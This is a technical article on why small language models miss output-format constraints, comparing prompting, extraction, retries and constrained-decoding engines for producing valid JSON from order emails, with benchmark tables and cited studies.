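Reasoning may not be worth its cost for a simple order. IBM recommends a limit of 8,192 new tokens for Granite with reasoning and 2,048 without, whereas the order emails in the earlier cost estimate took about 600 tokens each, including the instructions. If a model reaches its limit while still reasoning, it produces no reply. The reasoning text also has to be removed before the output reaches a JSON parser, which would fail on it as on any other preamble. Liquid AI strips reasoning sections before it scores replies on IFBench, counts an empty reply as failing every constraint, and cuts off replies that repeat endlessly. Anyone who uses a published score in a business plan should check that their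 own software also strips the reasoning.

### Which constraints small models miss

An average score hides large differences between kinds of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues broke down the results of an 8B Tülu 3 model by constraint type before giving it any targeted training.

| Benchmark | Kind of constraint | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Simple formats, such as titles and bullet points | 94.2% |
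| IFEval | Letter case | 82.9% |
| IFEval | Keywords | 79.3% |
| IFEval | Length | 68.6% |
| IFBench | Counting | 45.3% |
| IFBench | Formats | 35.2% |
| IFBench | Sentences | 13.3% |
| IFBench | Words | 7.0% |

Format failures have several plausible causes, but a cause can explain why small models lag only if it affects them more than it affects large models. Some commonly proposed causes affect models of all sizes about equally.

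**Few constraint types in training.** In the table, Tülu scores 94.2% on the simple formats in IFEval but only 35.2% on the new ones in IFBench, such as a table with prescribed columns. The new formats are also harder, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the gap. Unfamiliar constraints lowered large models' scores too. In mid-2025 Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, scored 92.1% on IFEval and 39.5% on IFBench, according to *Light-IF-8B*.

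**Counting letters and words.** A model processes text as token numbers, not letters. Qwen's 3.5 models have a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, so a common word is often a single token, and its number doesn't show how many letters the word has. To count them, the model must have learned the spelling from other text. Word limits are also awkward because some words take one token and others take several.

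The Tülu scores fit this explanation. The word constraints, which include palindromes and words of prime length, had the lowest score. Even among the familiar IFEval constraints, length was the weakest. An example on IBM's card shows how reasoning gets around the problem. When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", Granite first writes the letters out separately, numbers them and notes each r. Each letter is then a separate piece of text that the model can use in its next step. The example illustrates the mechanism, but a single example from the developer doesn't test it.

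Tokens make these constraints harder but not impossible. Training raised the Tülu model's score on words to 48.1% without changing its tokens. Large models also use tokens, but they may have learned more spellings or be better at keeping a running total. None of these results tests either idea. Letter counting hardly matters for an order in JSON, but when a reply is limited to 80 words, it is safer to count the words in code.

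**Planning the ending in advance.** Some constraints apply to the whole reply, so a model has to plan ahead to meet them. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of keeping two declarative sentences for every question. A model that has written seven statements and two questions can still reach that ratio, but only if it keeps track of the counts and doesn't stop too soon. Writing a reply of exactly 60 words that ends with "The Orders Team" takes similar planning.

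Tülu's 13.3% on sentence constraints is consistent with poor planning, but unfamiliar constraints or miscounting could explain it equally well. The 34-point advantage of the model with the reasoning template is better evidence of poor planning, because a draft gives the model a second chance to get the ending right. But that result shows only that drafting helps, since a model that planned well and then lost count would get the same final score.

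A small model may have enough capacity to read the order or to write valid JSON, but not to do both well in one pass. The lag seems smaller on general instructions than on exact formats. LLaMA-3-8B met 83% of the checklist items in InfoBench, a test of general instruction following, and GPT-4-turbo met 89% in results that Wang and colleagues took from another study. On VFF prompts with two constraints, LLaMA-3-8B scored 32% and GPT-4-turbo scored 53%.

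Wang and colleagues also had people rate LLaMA-3-8B's replies from 0 to 5. The average fell from 2.5 with one constraint to 1.9 with two and 1.6 with three. The raters judged content and constraints together, so missed constraints alone could have lowered the scores. A better test of whether formatting harms content would score the answers separately, with and without the format requirement. Constrained decoding, which forces the format during generation, allows this kind of comparison.

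Doing the task and following the constraint can also conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues observed that many models, when asked for the tiramisu recipe with no repeated words, write the recipe but break the constraint. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct tends to put the constraint first. This choice probably depends more on training than on size, and either choice fails part of the prompt.

**Habits such as preambles.** A habit can survive after a model has learned the format. Wang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B for the advantages of learning to code, with the entire output in JSON. The original model wrote an introduction and a numbered list, with no JSON. After one round of training, it produced the JSON but added an introductory sentence before it and a summary after it. It returned the object alone only after another round. After the first round, the model could clearly write JSON, but it failed the check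 because it surrounded the object with text, as if presenting it to a reader.

For most constraints, such habits account for few failures, as the small gap between strict and loose scores on IFEval showed. For JSON, they can account for nearly all failures, but they are easy to detect. If many failed replies contain a valid JSON object, the supplier has a habit to fix and doesn't need a larger model.

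### Evidence from inside the models

Looking at a model's internal activity could help separate these causes. Some internal trace of a constraint might fade if the model loses track of it halfway through a reply, but the trace should remain if the model keeps track of the constraint and can't count.

The closest evidence comes from Dong and colleagues, who trained a classifier on the internal activity of two small models. The classifier predicted failures better than the models' own confidence ratings did, so the internal activity contains some information about a coming failure that the ratings don't reliably reflect.

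That finding doesn't show why the model fails. The classifier might be detecting something as simple as the prompt's difficulty or the number of constraints in it. To establish a cause, researchers would have to change the internal activity while keeping the prompt the same, then see whether the model follows the constraint. They would also need to compare models of several sizes from the same family, because a mechanism found in one 8B model may work the same way in a model ten times larger.

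### Does compression break the format?

People who run small models locally often use quantized versions, which have small rounding errors in their weights. These errors change the score for each token, so a different token may rank first when the top scores are close. In a long JSON object, one wrong bracket is enough to fail the format check.

The measured loss from compression is small. AxionML's *Qwen3.5-9B-NVFP4* describes a version of Qwen3.5-9B compressed to NVFP4, a 4-bit number format from Nvidia. The compressed model scored 89.2% on IFEval, compared with 91.5% for the original, and 63.4% on IFBench, compared with 64.5%. Either difference could be chance. But the first eleven scores in the table, which also cover general knowledge, science, long documents and mathematics, all fell by 0.6 to 2.3 points. That would be very unlikely if compression had no effect.

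Another explanation is that the two versions were tested under different conditions. The scores given for the original are identical to those Qwen published, so AxionML may have copied them and tested only the compressed model. A small difference in settings could then lower every score. Either way, format following didn't suffer noticeably more than other abilities, and the drop on IFBench was one of the smaller ones.

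This evidence covers one compression method on one model, and a cruder method could do more damage. IFEval and IFBench also contain few long JSON objects, where a rare wrong token matters most. But on this evidence, compression lowers scores by a point or two, while the difference between last year's small model and this year's can be twenty points or more. For the same memory, a compressed recent model is likely to follow the supplier's formats better than an uncompressed old one.

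## Better prompts, retries and repair

The easiest remedies change the prompt, or change the model's reply before it reaches the parser. They need no training or special decoding software, and the supplier can try most of them in an afternoon.

### A clear prompt with an example

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, measured how much the prompt matters for three small models. The models solved the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, and each reply had to be a JSON object with the fields `reasoning` and `answer`. The main score was *output accuracy*, the share of replies that are both correct and valid JSON. *Task accuracy* counts correct answers in any format. (The study also tested constrained decoding, the subject of the next section.)

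| Model | Task accuracy, no system prompt | Output accuracy, no system prompt | Output accuracy, simple JSON prompt | Output accuracy, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 0% | 44.4% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 0% | 0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.1% | 0% | 74.3% | 85.8% |

The zeros without a system prompt mean little because nothing in the prompt asked for JSON, so the simple prompt is the real baseline. It told the model to solve the problem step by step and respond with a JSON object with two named keys. It didn't include an example or forbid text or code fences around the object.

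The obvious addition to the prompt is an example of a finished output. For the supplier, that would be a short invented email followed by the exact JSON it should produce. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested this on a very similar job, turning 995 emails (support tickets, sick notes, equipment loans) into JSON. It compared five setups on 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. A prompt with the schema and an example, without enforcement by the software, came first for 11 of the models, more than any other setup. The schema and the example always appeared together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

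Good structure also didn't guarantee good content. DeepSeek-R1 8B gave 611 readable but flawed replies with this prompt. None lacked a required field, but 97% had at least one wrong value.

A fact-checking experiment in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) better isolates the effect of examples. Aarnes and Setty asked Qwen3-8B to judge claims and reply with a JSON object containing one true-or-false label. With a 4-bit version of the model, 10% to 18% of replies failed to parse, depending on the group of claims. Adding two examples to the prompt cut that to under 3%. The uncompressed model oddly did worse, with 40% to 56% of replies failing without the examples and 10% to 15% with them.

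Examples can also teach the wrong format. Aarnes and Setty tried another prompt with several worked examples, each with a line of reasoning before the JSON label. With this prompt, 58.3% of replies failed to parse, and nearly all of those had a valid label inside a longer text. The model had probably learned from the examples to include an explanation. Example replies should match the format the software needs exactly, with no extra text.

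One example may be enough. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on sorting 200 news articles into four topics, with instructions to reply with only the topic. Its F1 score was 0.53 with no examples, 0.86 with one and 0.55 with eight. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B did best with none. Because these scores combine wrong topics with unreadable replies, it is unclear how much of the change was due to format. Still, they are a good reason to compare zero, one and three examples on your own test emails instead of assuming that more is better.

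### Letting a stronger model rewrite the prompt

The last column of the GSM8K table comes from AloLab, a program that rewrites the system prompt in response to the small model's failures. Each round works as follows:

1. The small model answers 150 practice problems with the current prompt.
2. A program checks every reply for valid JSON and a correct answer.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the replies and verdicts, and lists recurring failures and successes.
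4. A second call to Claude rewrites the prompt to fix the failures while keeping what works.

A run starts from the simple prompt, makes three rewrites, and keeps whichever version scores highest on 100 separate problems. On GSM8K that takes about 1,000 calls to the small model and six to Claude. These calls are made only once, and the finished prompt runs at about the usual speed. Because Claude receives the small model's replies, the supplier should again use invented emails.

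The result depends heavily on the helper model. When Galeone and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5 with the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, Llama's average over five runs fell from 84.2% to 61.0%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%. Even with Sonnet, the rewritten prompts in one of the five Qwen runs produced almost no valid JSON. That run finished at 74.3%, the same as the simple prompt, presumably because the selection step reverted to the original prompt.

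All four authors work at Alomana, the company that developed AloLab, so they had an interest in a large gap between the simple prompt and the rewritten one. Their choice of baseline widened that gap. They wrote the simple prompt without looking at any replies, and they didn't test fixing it by hand after reading a few failures, which is what most people would do next. For Gemma, the decisive rewrite was an instruction to output a raw JSON object without markdown or code blocks, which raised output accuracy on the practice run's validation problems from 0% to about 80%. As the authors argue, nobody could have predicted the need for this instruction, but anyone who had read one failed reply could have written it.

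The loop did find a less obvious fix on MATH, a set of harder problems. The simple prompt suggested LaTeX, a notation for formulas in which commands begin with a backslash. JSON uses the backslash to start escape sequences, so `\sqrt` makes the object invalid. `\times` is arguably worse, because a JSON parser reads `\t` as a tab and accepts the corrupted value. A model told to double every backslash may not do so reliably. The loop changed the prompt to specify plain text such as `sqrt(5)` and `3/4` instead, and Llama's output accuracy rose from 8.5% to 39.0%. The supplier can similarly ask the model to write the inches in `12" ruler` as "in", so that no quotation mark needs escaping.

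### Removing fences and preambles

Gemma scored 0% with the simple prompt only because it put every JSON object inside Markdown fences, which the parser rejected. When Galeone and colleagues used a more tolerant program to find the answers, 88.4% were correct, slightly more than the 87.4% that Gemma reached with the rewritten prompt. One line of code that removes the fences would probably have recovered most of those answers. They didn't test this repair, and 88.4% is an upper limit on what it could achieve, because their program could find answers in other ways too. GPT-4o also scored 0% with the simple prompt for the same reason, although 95.7% of its answers were correct, so adding fences varies by model and isn't limited to small ones.

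This function, which uses Python's `json` module like the order checker, removes a fence, a preamble and a closing remark in one step:

```python
def extract_object(reply):
    start = reply.find("{")
    if start == -1:
        return reply
    try:
        order, end = json.JSONDecoder().raw_decode(reply, start)
    except ValueError:
        return reply
    return reply[start:end]
```

`raw_decode` parses one JSON value from a given position and returns the position where it ends, `end`. Keeping only the text between those positions removes everything around the object without changing the object itself. The checker then runs on the extracted text, which is also what the stock system receives. If a reply contains two objects, perhaps a draft and a correction, the function returns the first, so a cautious version would reject any reply with another opening bracket after `end`.

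*IDEAL-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about room layouts, goes further. It trims spaces, strips code fences, extracts the first complete block in curly brackets and finally adds closing brackets to replies that were cut short. It doesn't correct quotation marks or escapes, because that could alter the content. For an order, even adding brackets is too risky. If a reply ordering paper and staplers reached its length limit after the paper, the repair would produce a valid order without the staplers.

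Removing the fence doesn't always leave an object that meets the schema. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) examined 681 fenced replies from Claude models, which are not small. Only 48.0% met the schema after the fence was removed, and most of the others had a text field over its length limit. The share that met the schema ranged from 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90% for Claude Sonnet 5. A supplier that counted an order as fixed whenever it removed a fence would overestimate its success rate.

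Recovered answers can also be less accurate. For the prompt with 58.3% failures, Aarnes and Setty tried a looser parser that accepted the first label anywhere in the reply. Failures fell to 1.9%, and overall accuracy on the readable replies rose from 85.7% to 90.2%. But accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.5% on true claims that had been reworded without changing their meaning, because the strict parser had been accidentally discarding wrong answers about those claims.

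### Retrying with the error message

If the extracted object still fails, the software can prompt the model again. At temperature 0 the same prompt normally produces the same reply, so either the prompt or the temperature has to change. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, recommend classifying the fault, stating it in the next prompt and limiting the number of retries. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) asks a Qwen model to correct its invalid JSON, and raises the temperature from 0 to 0.2 so that a second retry can differ from the first. Its correction prompt also allows the model to skip an item that looks like gibberish, but in an order such an item could be a product code.

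The content of the error message matters a great deal. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B plan its way through 50 simple text adventure games. The model wrote a list of commands as JSON, a program tried them, and the model had up to four attempts.

| Feedback after a failure | Games solved |
|---|---|
| The raw error, such as "command 1 is not admissible" | 8 of 50 |
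| Where the fault was and what the model had written | 9 of 50 |
| The same, plus a list of commands allowed at that point | 29 of 50 |

The first attempt solved between six and eight games in every condition, so nearly all the difference between conditions came from the retries. The number of wins was the same whether the full feedback was in prose or JSON. More attempts with the raw error didn't help either. On 15 of the games, the model solved two whether it had four attempts or eight.

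A list of allowed commands gives away more of the answer than most format errors could. But a schema often does imply a short list of alternatives, such as the permitted field names or types. Instead of "validation failed", the supplier's software could return this:

```text
items[0].unit_price is the text "4.20".
It must be a number without quotation marks: 4.20
```

Software should remove any code fence from a reply before checking it and writing an error message. In Verma's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 put a fence around all 475 of its first replies. The error message reported only a parsing failure, even when a text field inside the fence was also too long. In all 24 tasks that used up their four attempts, the final reply had a field over its length limit, and that same field had been too long in the first reply. If the software had removed the fence first, its first error message could have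 identified the overlong field. Verma recommends this order but didn't test whether it saves retries.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that silent retries worked better than showing the error in its interactive tasks, because models often repeated an invalid query after seeing the error. In the procedure it describes, however, models saw an error message only after up to 20 silent retries, so the comparison is hardly fair: error messages were tried only on the cases that silent retries had failed to solve. The sensible compromise is to send one specific error message and, if the model repeats the same fault, start again from the original prompt at a higher temperature.

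### Drawing several replies and keeping one that passes

Retries can raise the pass rate considerably if the attempts are independent. A model that passes 60% of the time would fail four times in a row only 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴), so at least one of four attempts would pass about 97% of the time.

To collect training examples, Wang and colleagues sampled replies to 9,865 VFF prompts with one constraint each. They then retried the prompts that had failed, adding one of the model's own wrong replies to each prompt as a demonstration.

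| Round | Prompts tried | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,865 | 6,945 | 70.4% |
| 2 | 2,920 | 673 | 23.1% |
| 3 | 2,247 | 104 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 2,143 | 53 | 2.5% |

The total success rate was 78.8%, and most of the gain came from the second round. Four independent attempts, each with a 70.4% chance of success, would have succeeded at least once on 99.2% of the prompts.

The reason is that prompts differ in difficulty, and the ones that fail in each round are mostly the hard ones. The first two rounds would have the same results if the model passed 78% of the prompts about nine times in ten and never passed the rest. There would then be 65 passes in the third round and six in the fourth. The actual numbers were higher, so there must also be a few prompts that the model passes only occasionally.

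Repeated sampling without the wrong reply in the prompt succeeded on only 55.1% of prompts, which is lower than the first round alone. The demonstration was therefore presumably in the prompt from the first round and helped more than repeated sampling. The result is also some evidence for showing a model its mistakes.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general rule. If a model passes a particular prompt with probability *p*, then *N* attempts succeed on it with probability

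1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

and the overall success rate is the average of this over all prompts. Putting the average *p* into the formula gives too high a figure unless every prompt is equally hard. Take an average of 60% again, with four attempts. If *p* is 60% for every email, the result is 97%. If half the emails have a *p* of 90% and half 30%, it is 88%. If the model always succeeds on 60% of the emails and never on the others, it stays at 60%. The supplier can find out which case it is in by running 50 test emails ten times each and counting how many never pass.

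Retrying works well when a model fails erratically. Dong and colleagues drew several replies to each IFEval++ prompt at temperature 1 and counted the prompt as passed if any reply passed the checker. With three replies per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each passed all ten versions of a test case more often than LLaMA-3.3-70B, the most reliable open model in the study. The gains levelled off at around 12 replies.

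The comparison gave the small models three attempts and the large one a single attempt at temperature 0, so it doesn't show that a 4B model is more reliable than a 70B one. Retrying the small model may still be worthwhile, because computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters. Three replies from a 4B model take about a sixth as much computation as one equally long reply from a 70B model, though Qwen3-4B loses some of that saving by generating reasoning before it replies.

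Generating replies one at a time and stopping at the first that passes uses fewer model calls than generating a fixed batch. If each attempt passes 90% of the time, this takes an average of 1.1 calls per order, compared with four for a batch of four. A batch makes sense when speed matters more than the amount of computation.

Every extra attempt is also another chance for a wrong reply to pass the checker. Suppose a confusing email leads to a correct order 5% of the time, a valid order with wrong quantities 10% of the time and broken JSON otherwise. With enough attempts one will pass, but two times out of three it will have the wrong quantities. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that in mathematical reasoning, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed. An order that passes on the first attempt is more trustworthy than one that passes on the tenth. Three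 or four attempts are enough for most orders, and after that an employee should read the email.

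## Forcing the format during generation

*Constrained decoding* blocks, at every step of generation, each token that would break the required format. This rules out invalid replies, which prompts and retries only make less likely. For example, the reply to an order email can't begin with "Sure", even if the model gives that word a high probability. The method needs access to the model's token scores, which anyone who runs an open-weight model has.

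### From a schema to a mask

The supplier starts with a *JSON schema*, a JSON document that lists the permitted fields and their types. For one item of an order it could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["product", "quantity", "unit_price"],
  "properties": {
    "product": {"type": "string"},
    "quantity": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
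    "unit_price": {"type": "number"}
  }
}
```

A constrained-decoding program, or *engine*, uses the schema as follows:

1. It compiles the schema into rules about what may follow what. Some engines build a *finite-state machine*, which has a fixed set of states and permitted moves between them. Others build a *context-free grammar*, whose rules can refer to themselves, so that brackets can nest to any depth.
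2. During generation, it keeps track of the current position in those rules, such as "just after the colon that follows `unit_price`".
3. It finds the legal tokens at that position. A token is legal if at least one continuation would still produce a valid object.
4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is called *masking*.
5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. This is called *renormalizing*.
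6. It picks a token, adds it to the reply and repeats the process until the object is complete.

Suppose the model has just written `"unit_price": ` and has four candidates for the next token.

| Next token | Probability before | Legal | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 45% | no | 0% |
| `4` | 36% | yes | 90% |
| `£` | 15% | no | 0% |
| `42` | 4% | yes | 10% |

The legal tokens have a total probability of 40%, so masking raises the probability of `4` from 36% to 36/40, or 90%. At temperature 0, the unmasked model would have opened a quotation mark and failed the type check, while the masked model writes `4` and can go on to `4.20`. But the mask also allows `42`, since it starts a valid number too. The model is still nine times as likely to choose `4` as `42`, but the chance of starting the wrong price has risen from 4% to 10%.

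Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the total probability of the legal tokens the *feasible mass*, α. If a complete valid reply *y* has probability P(*y*) without the mask, then with the mask it has probability

P(*y*) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

where *T* is the number of tokens. They measure the distortion at each step as log(1/α). This is 0 when every token the model might choose is legal, 0.9 in the price example, and 4.6 when the model gave the legal tokens only 1%. The largest values tend to come at the start of a reply, when the model is about to write a sentence and the only legal token is a bracket.

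The guarantee covers only replies that finish, so a reply that reaches its token limit halfway through an object is still invalid. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied masking while Qwen3.5-2B generated JSON replies to arithmetic problems. About 12% of the replies still failed to parse, presumably because they reached the token limit.

### Outlines, XGrammar and llguidance

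Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, timed two widely used engines, Outlines and XGrammar, on five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Glenn (2026), in *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models*, used a third engine, llguidance, with compressed versions of Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B models on a 16-gigabyte graphics card.

| Engine | Time to compile a schema | Effect on generation | Measured by |
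|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average, 19.5 at most | 9% to 13% slower on four of five models | Chavan |
| XGrammar | 4 to 8 milliseconds | 1.6% to 3.7% slower on four models, 8% faster on one | Chavan |
| llguidance | – | 0.06 seconds slower (E2B), 0.20 seconds faster (E4B) | Glenn |

The small speed-ups are probably noise. XGrammar and llguidance ran on different tasks and hardware, so the table can't show which is faster, but either is fast enough for order emails. Outlines' compile time matters less than it seems if the software compiles the order schema once and reuses the result. It would matter for a service that receives a new schema with every request.

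An engine's *coverage* is the share of schemas that it can compile and enforce correctly. Outlines and XGrammar both handled all 14 of Chavan's schemas, but those were fairly simple. Outlines turns a schema into a finite-state machine, which, unlike a context-free grammar, can't represent unlimited nesting, such as a parts list in which any part can have its own parts list. Engines may also differ in which of the rarer JSON Schema keywords they enforce, and silently ignoring a keyword would be worse than stopping with an error. JSONSchemaBench, a test with about 10,000 real schemas, compares six engines partly for this reason. The order form has a fixed depth and uses common keywords, so coverage shouldn't decide which engine the supplier chooses. The supplier should still run the order checker on masked replies.

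### What a grammar can't practically express

A grammar works well when the answer must come from a fixed list. One of Glenn's tasks was sorting customers' complaints about cars into 24 categories. The prompt listed the categories, but Gemma 4 E4B often answered with something else, and masking everything outside the list raised its quality score by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A grammar can also control the number of items in a list. Glenn's software accepts settings such as "exactly three" or "between one and five" and builds them into the grammar.

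A finite-state machine can enforce an 80-word limit, but it can't make the model plan a shorter letter. After the eightieth word, it only allows the model to close the text field, so the letter may stop in the middle of a sentence and still pass the checker.

Other constraints, such as forbidding repeated words, need too much memory because the machine must have a separate state for each set of words the reply could already have used. With only 20 possible words there are 2²⁰ sets, or about a million states, and each further word doubles the number. A rule that the total must equal the sum of the item prices needs arithmetic, which is easier to do in ordinary code after the reply is complete. Like the order checker, a grammar also can't compare the quantity with the email.

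### Valid replies with wrong values

Chavan's 14 tasks covered JSON objects, given schemas, data extraction and function calls, in which a model names a program to run and supplies its inputs. Without masking, the two weakest models (Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B) produced valid output on 11 tasks (79%). With either engine, all five models produced valid output on all 14.

Some of these repairs also corrected the content. On a receipt, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini had written prices as text, such as `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"`. The mask allowed only numbers, and both models then wrote the correct ones. In another task, the model had to search the web and then send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without a mask, because one call was enough to satisfy the schema. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A stricter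 schema could have required both calls, but it couldn't have ensured that the email said anything meaningful.

With only 14 tasks, each result changes the validity rate by 7 percentage points. A much larger test shows that valid output can often be wrong, even without masking. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, then compared each value in the reply with a reference answer. On 5,000 text records, Schematron-8B produced valid output 99.0% of the time, but only 75.4% of its values were right, and only 38.4% of its replies were entirely right. (These averages give complex schemas more weight.) GLM-4.7 had the highest share of correct values, at 83.0%.

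The scoring is strict. "United States" counts as wrong if the reference is "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. But many errors are real. Given a transcript of a meeting about a product for people aged 15 to 35, one model returned "25 to 35", an error that no schema validator would catch.

Masking can't do much about errors of this kind. Even if it had turned every invalid reply from Schematron-8B into a perfect one, value accuracy would have risen by only about one percentage point. Singh and colleagues tried schema enforcement on 115 meeting transcripts with three large commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's validity rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, but its value accuracy rose only from 23.7% to 27.0%. GPT-5.4's validity fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. Full enforcement should have prevented that drop unless more replies ran into the length limit.

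### Reported losses

Critics say masking also introduces wrong values, which would be a more serious problem than failing to correct them. The dispute goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) by Tam and colleagues. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, it found that models were less accurate when they reasoned inside a JSON schema than when they reasoned freely. Dottxt, the company behind Outlines, replied that the comparison was unfair.

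*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports the most striking loss of accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct received 200 meeting requests and had to return a JSON object with the date, start time, duration, attendee and topic for each. All 200 replies were valid both when only the prompt asked for JSON and when the schema was enforced, but enforcement lowered the share of correct replies from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 incorrect replies under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. For instance, a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute one, which a calendar would accept and book.

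Galeone and colleagues found accuracy losses in models of the size the supplier would use. They tested two masked setups on the same arithmetic problems they used for the prompts in the previous section. The table gives output accuracy.

| Model | JSON prompt, no mask | Mask, no system prompt | Mask, maths prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 15.3% | 22.9% |
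| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 46.9% |

With the mask and no system prompt, 52.4% of Gemma's outputs were exact duplicates. The masked runs also took between 3.6 and 8.2 times as long as free replies, which is hard to reconcile with the near-zero slowdowns for XGrammar and llguidance. Longer replies can't explain all of the difference, since the limit was 512 tokens and a worked solution already takes well over a hundred. A slow engine, or one that recompiled the grammar for each request, seems more likely. The supplier should time its own setup before assuming either figure.

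Large models can lose accuracy too. In Matveev (2026), *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4's first-attempt accuracy on four kinds of business record fell from 92.5% to 35.0% when the service enforced JSON. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy rose from 0% to 75%, and Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed.

### The case that masking does no harm

Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking can't lower accuracy if the prompt and the required format stay the same. Their proof follows from the formula above. If the correct answer is valid under the grammar, masking divides its probability by a product of α values, each at most 1, so the probability can't fall.

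The same is true at temperature 0. If the model would have written a correct and valid reply without the mask, every token in that reply was legal and the most likely choice, so the engine picks the same tokens with the mask on.

They then tested ten models of 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, using the same prompt with and without the mask. The table shows results for the four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, the set of arithmetic problems that Galeone and colleagues used.

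| Model | JSON, no mask | JSON, masked | Free reasoning, then masked JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2% | 91.9% | 93.9% |

Most of the gain came from more replies parsing, while the models' arithmetic stayed about as good as before. Without the mask, 62.6% of Qwen3-8B's replies parsed, and about 91% of those were correct. With the mask, nearly all parsed, and again about 91% were correct. For Llama 3 8B, 72% of parsed replies were correct with or without the mask.

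A grammar can also include information about the answer, such as its length. In another task, the models had to join the last letters of four names. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely first, it scored 53.6% with masking for format alone and 71.0% when the grammar also required exactly four letters. In one reply, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". With the four-letter rule, the answer became "oyaa".

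The supplier could similarly restrict `product` to the names in its catalogue. This is safe only if the right answer is always on the list. If a customer orders something the supplier doesn't stock, the engine will force the model to name a different product, so the list needs an entry such as "not in catalogue".

### Explaining the losses

The two sides often measure different things. Suppose a model answers 100 problems, 80 in prose and 20 in JSON, and gets 70 of the prose answers and 10 of the JSON answers right. Suppose also that with a mask that forces an opening bracket, all 100 answers are JSON and 50 are right. The mask then raises accuracy from 10% to 50% for software that reads only JSON, but lowers it from 80% to 50% for someone who can also read the prose answers.

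This accounts for much of the loss that Reddy and colleagues attribute to masking. On 500 harder mathematics problems, they report that masking cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 71.2% to 43.6% with the same JSON prompt. But the higher score counts correct answers in any format. Elsewhere they score what appears to be the same setup on answer and format together:

| Model | No mask, answer only | No mask, answer and format | Masked |
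|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

Masking did not lower these models' results on the stricter score, but it did lower the 14B model's GSM8K score by almost 5 points.

**Prompts that don't match the grammar.** Galeone and colleagues left the format instructions out of both masked setups because the grammar was supposed to handle the format. The models therefore had to write JSON without being told to. Nguyen and colleagues described the JSON object in the prompt, and Gemma 2 9B scored 86.7% with a mask, compared with 15% to 23% in Galeone and colleagues' masked setups. The prompt is the most obvious difference, but it may not explain the whole gap because the engines and grammars also differed.

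Nguyen and colleagues isolated the effect in a smaller experiment. They prompted four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters to classify film reviews by answering "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A mask that banned them and allowed words such as "Good" and "Disappointing" instead lowered it by 6 to 9 points. Enforcing a format that the prompt contradicts clearly harms accuracy, though the losses here were smaller than Galeone's.

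**Field order.** An engine may force fields into the order the schema lists them, while a JSON validator accepts any order. If `answer` comes before `reasoning`, the model has to answer before it reasons. Answering first can't explain the results of Reddy and colleagues, whose schema puts the steps first. None of these studies changed only the field order.

Field order is one of the few remaining explanations for Ray's calendar result. All the unmasked replies were valid, so a mask that blocked only invalid replies would have had almost nothing to block and, by the argument above, couldn't have lowered accuracy by 43.5 points. The engine may have imposed a field order or spacing that the model didn't normally use, or the two setups may have had different prompts. The prompt in the appendix doesn't name the required fields, yet a 1.5B model produced all of them in the right structure 200 times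 out of 200, so the unmasked runs presumably had fuller instructions. Rerunning the test with identical prompts, and with the schema's fields in the model's usual order, would show whether these differences caused the drop.

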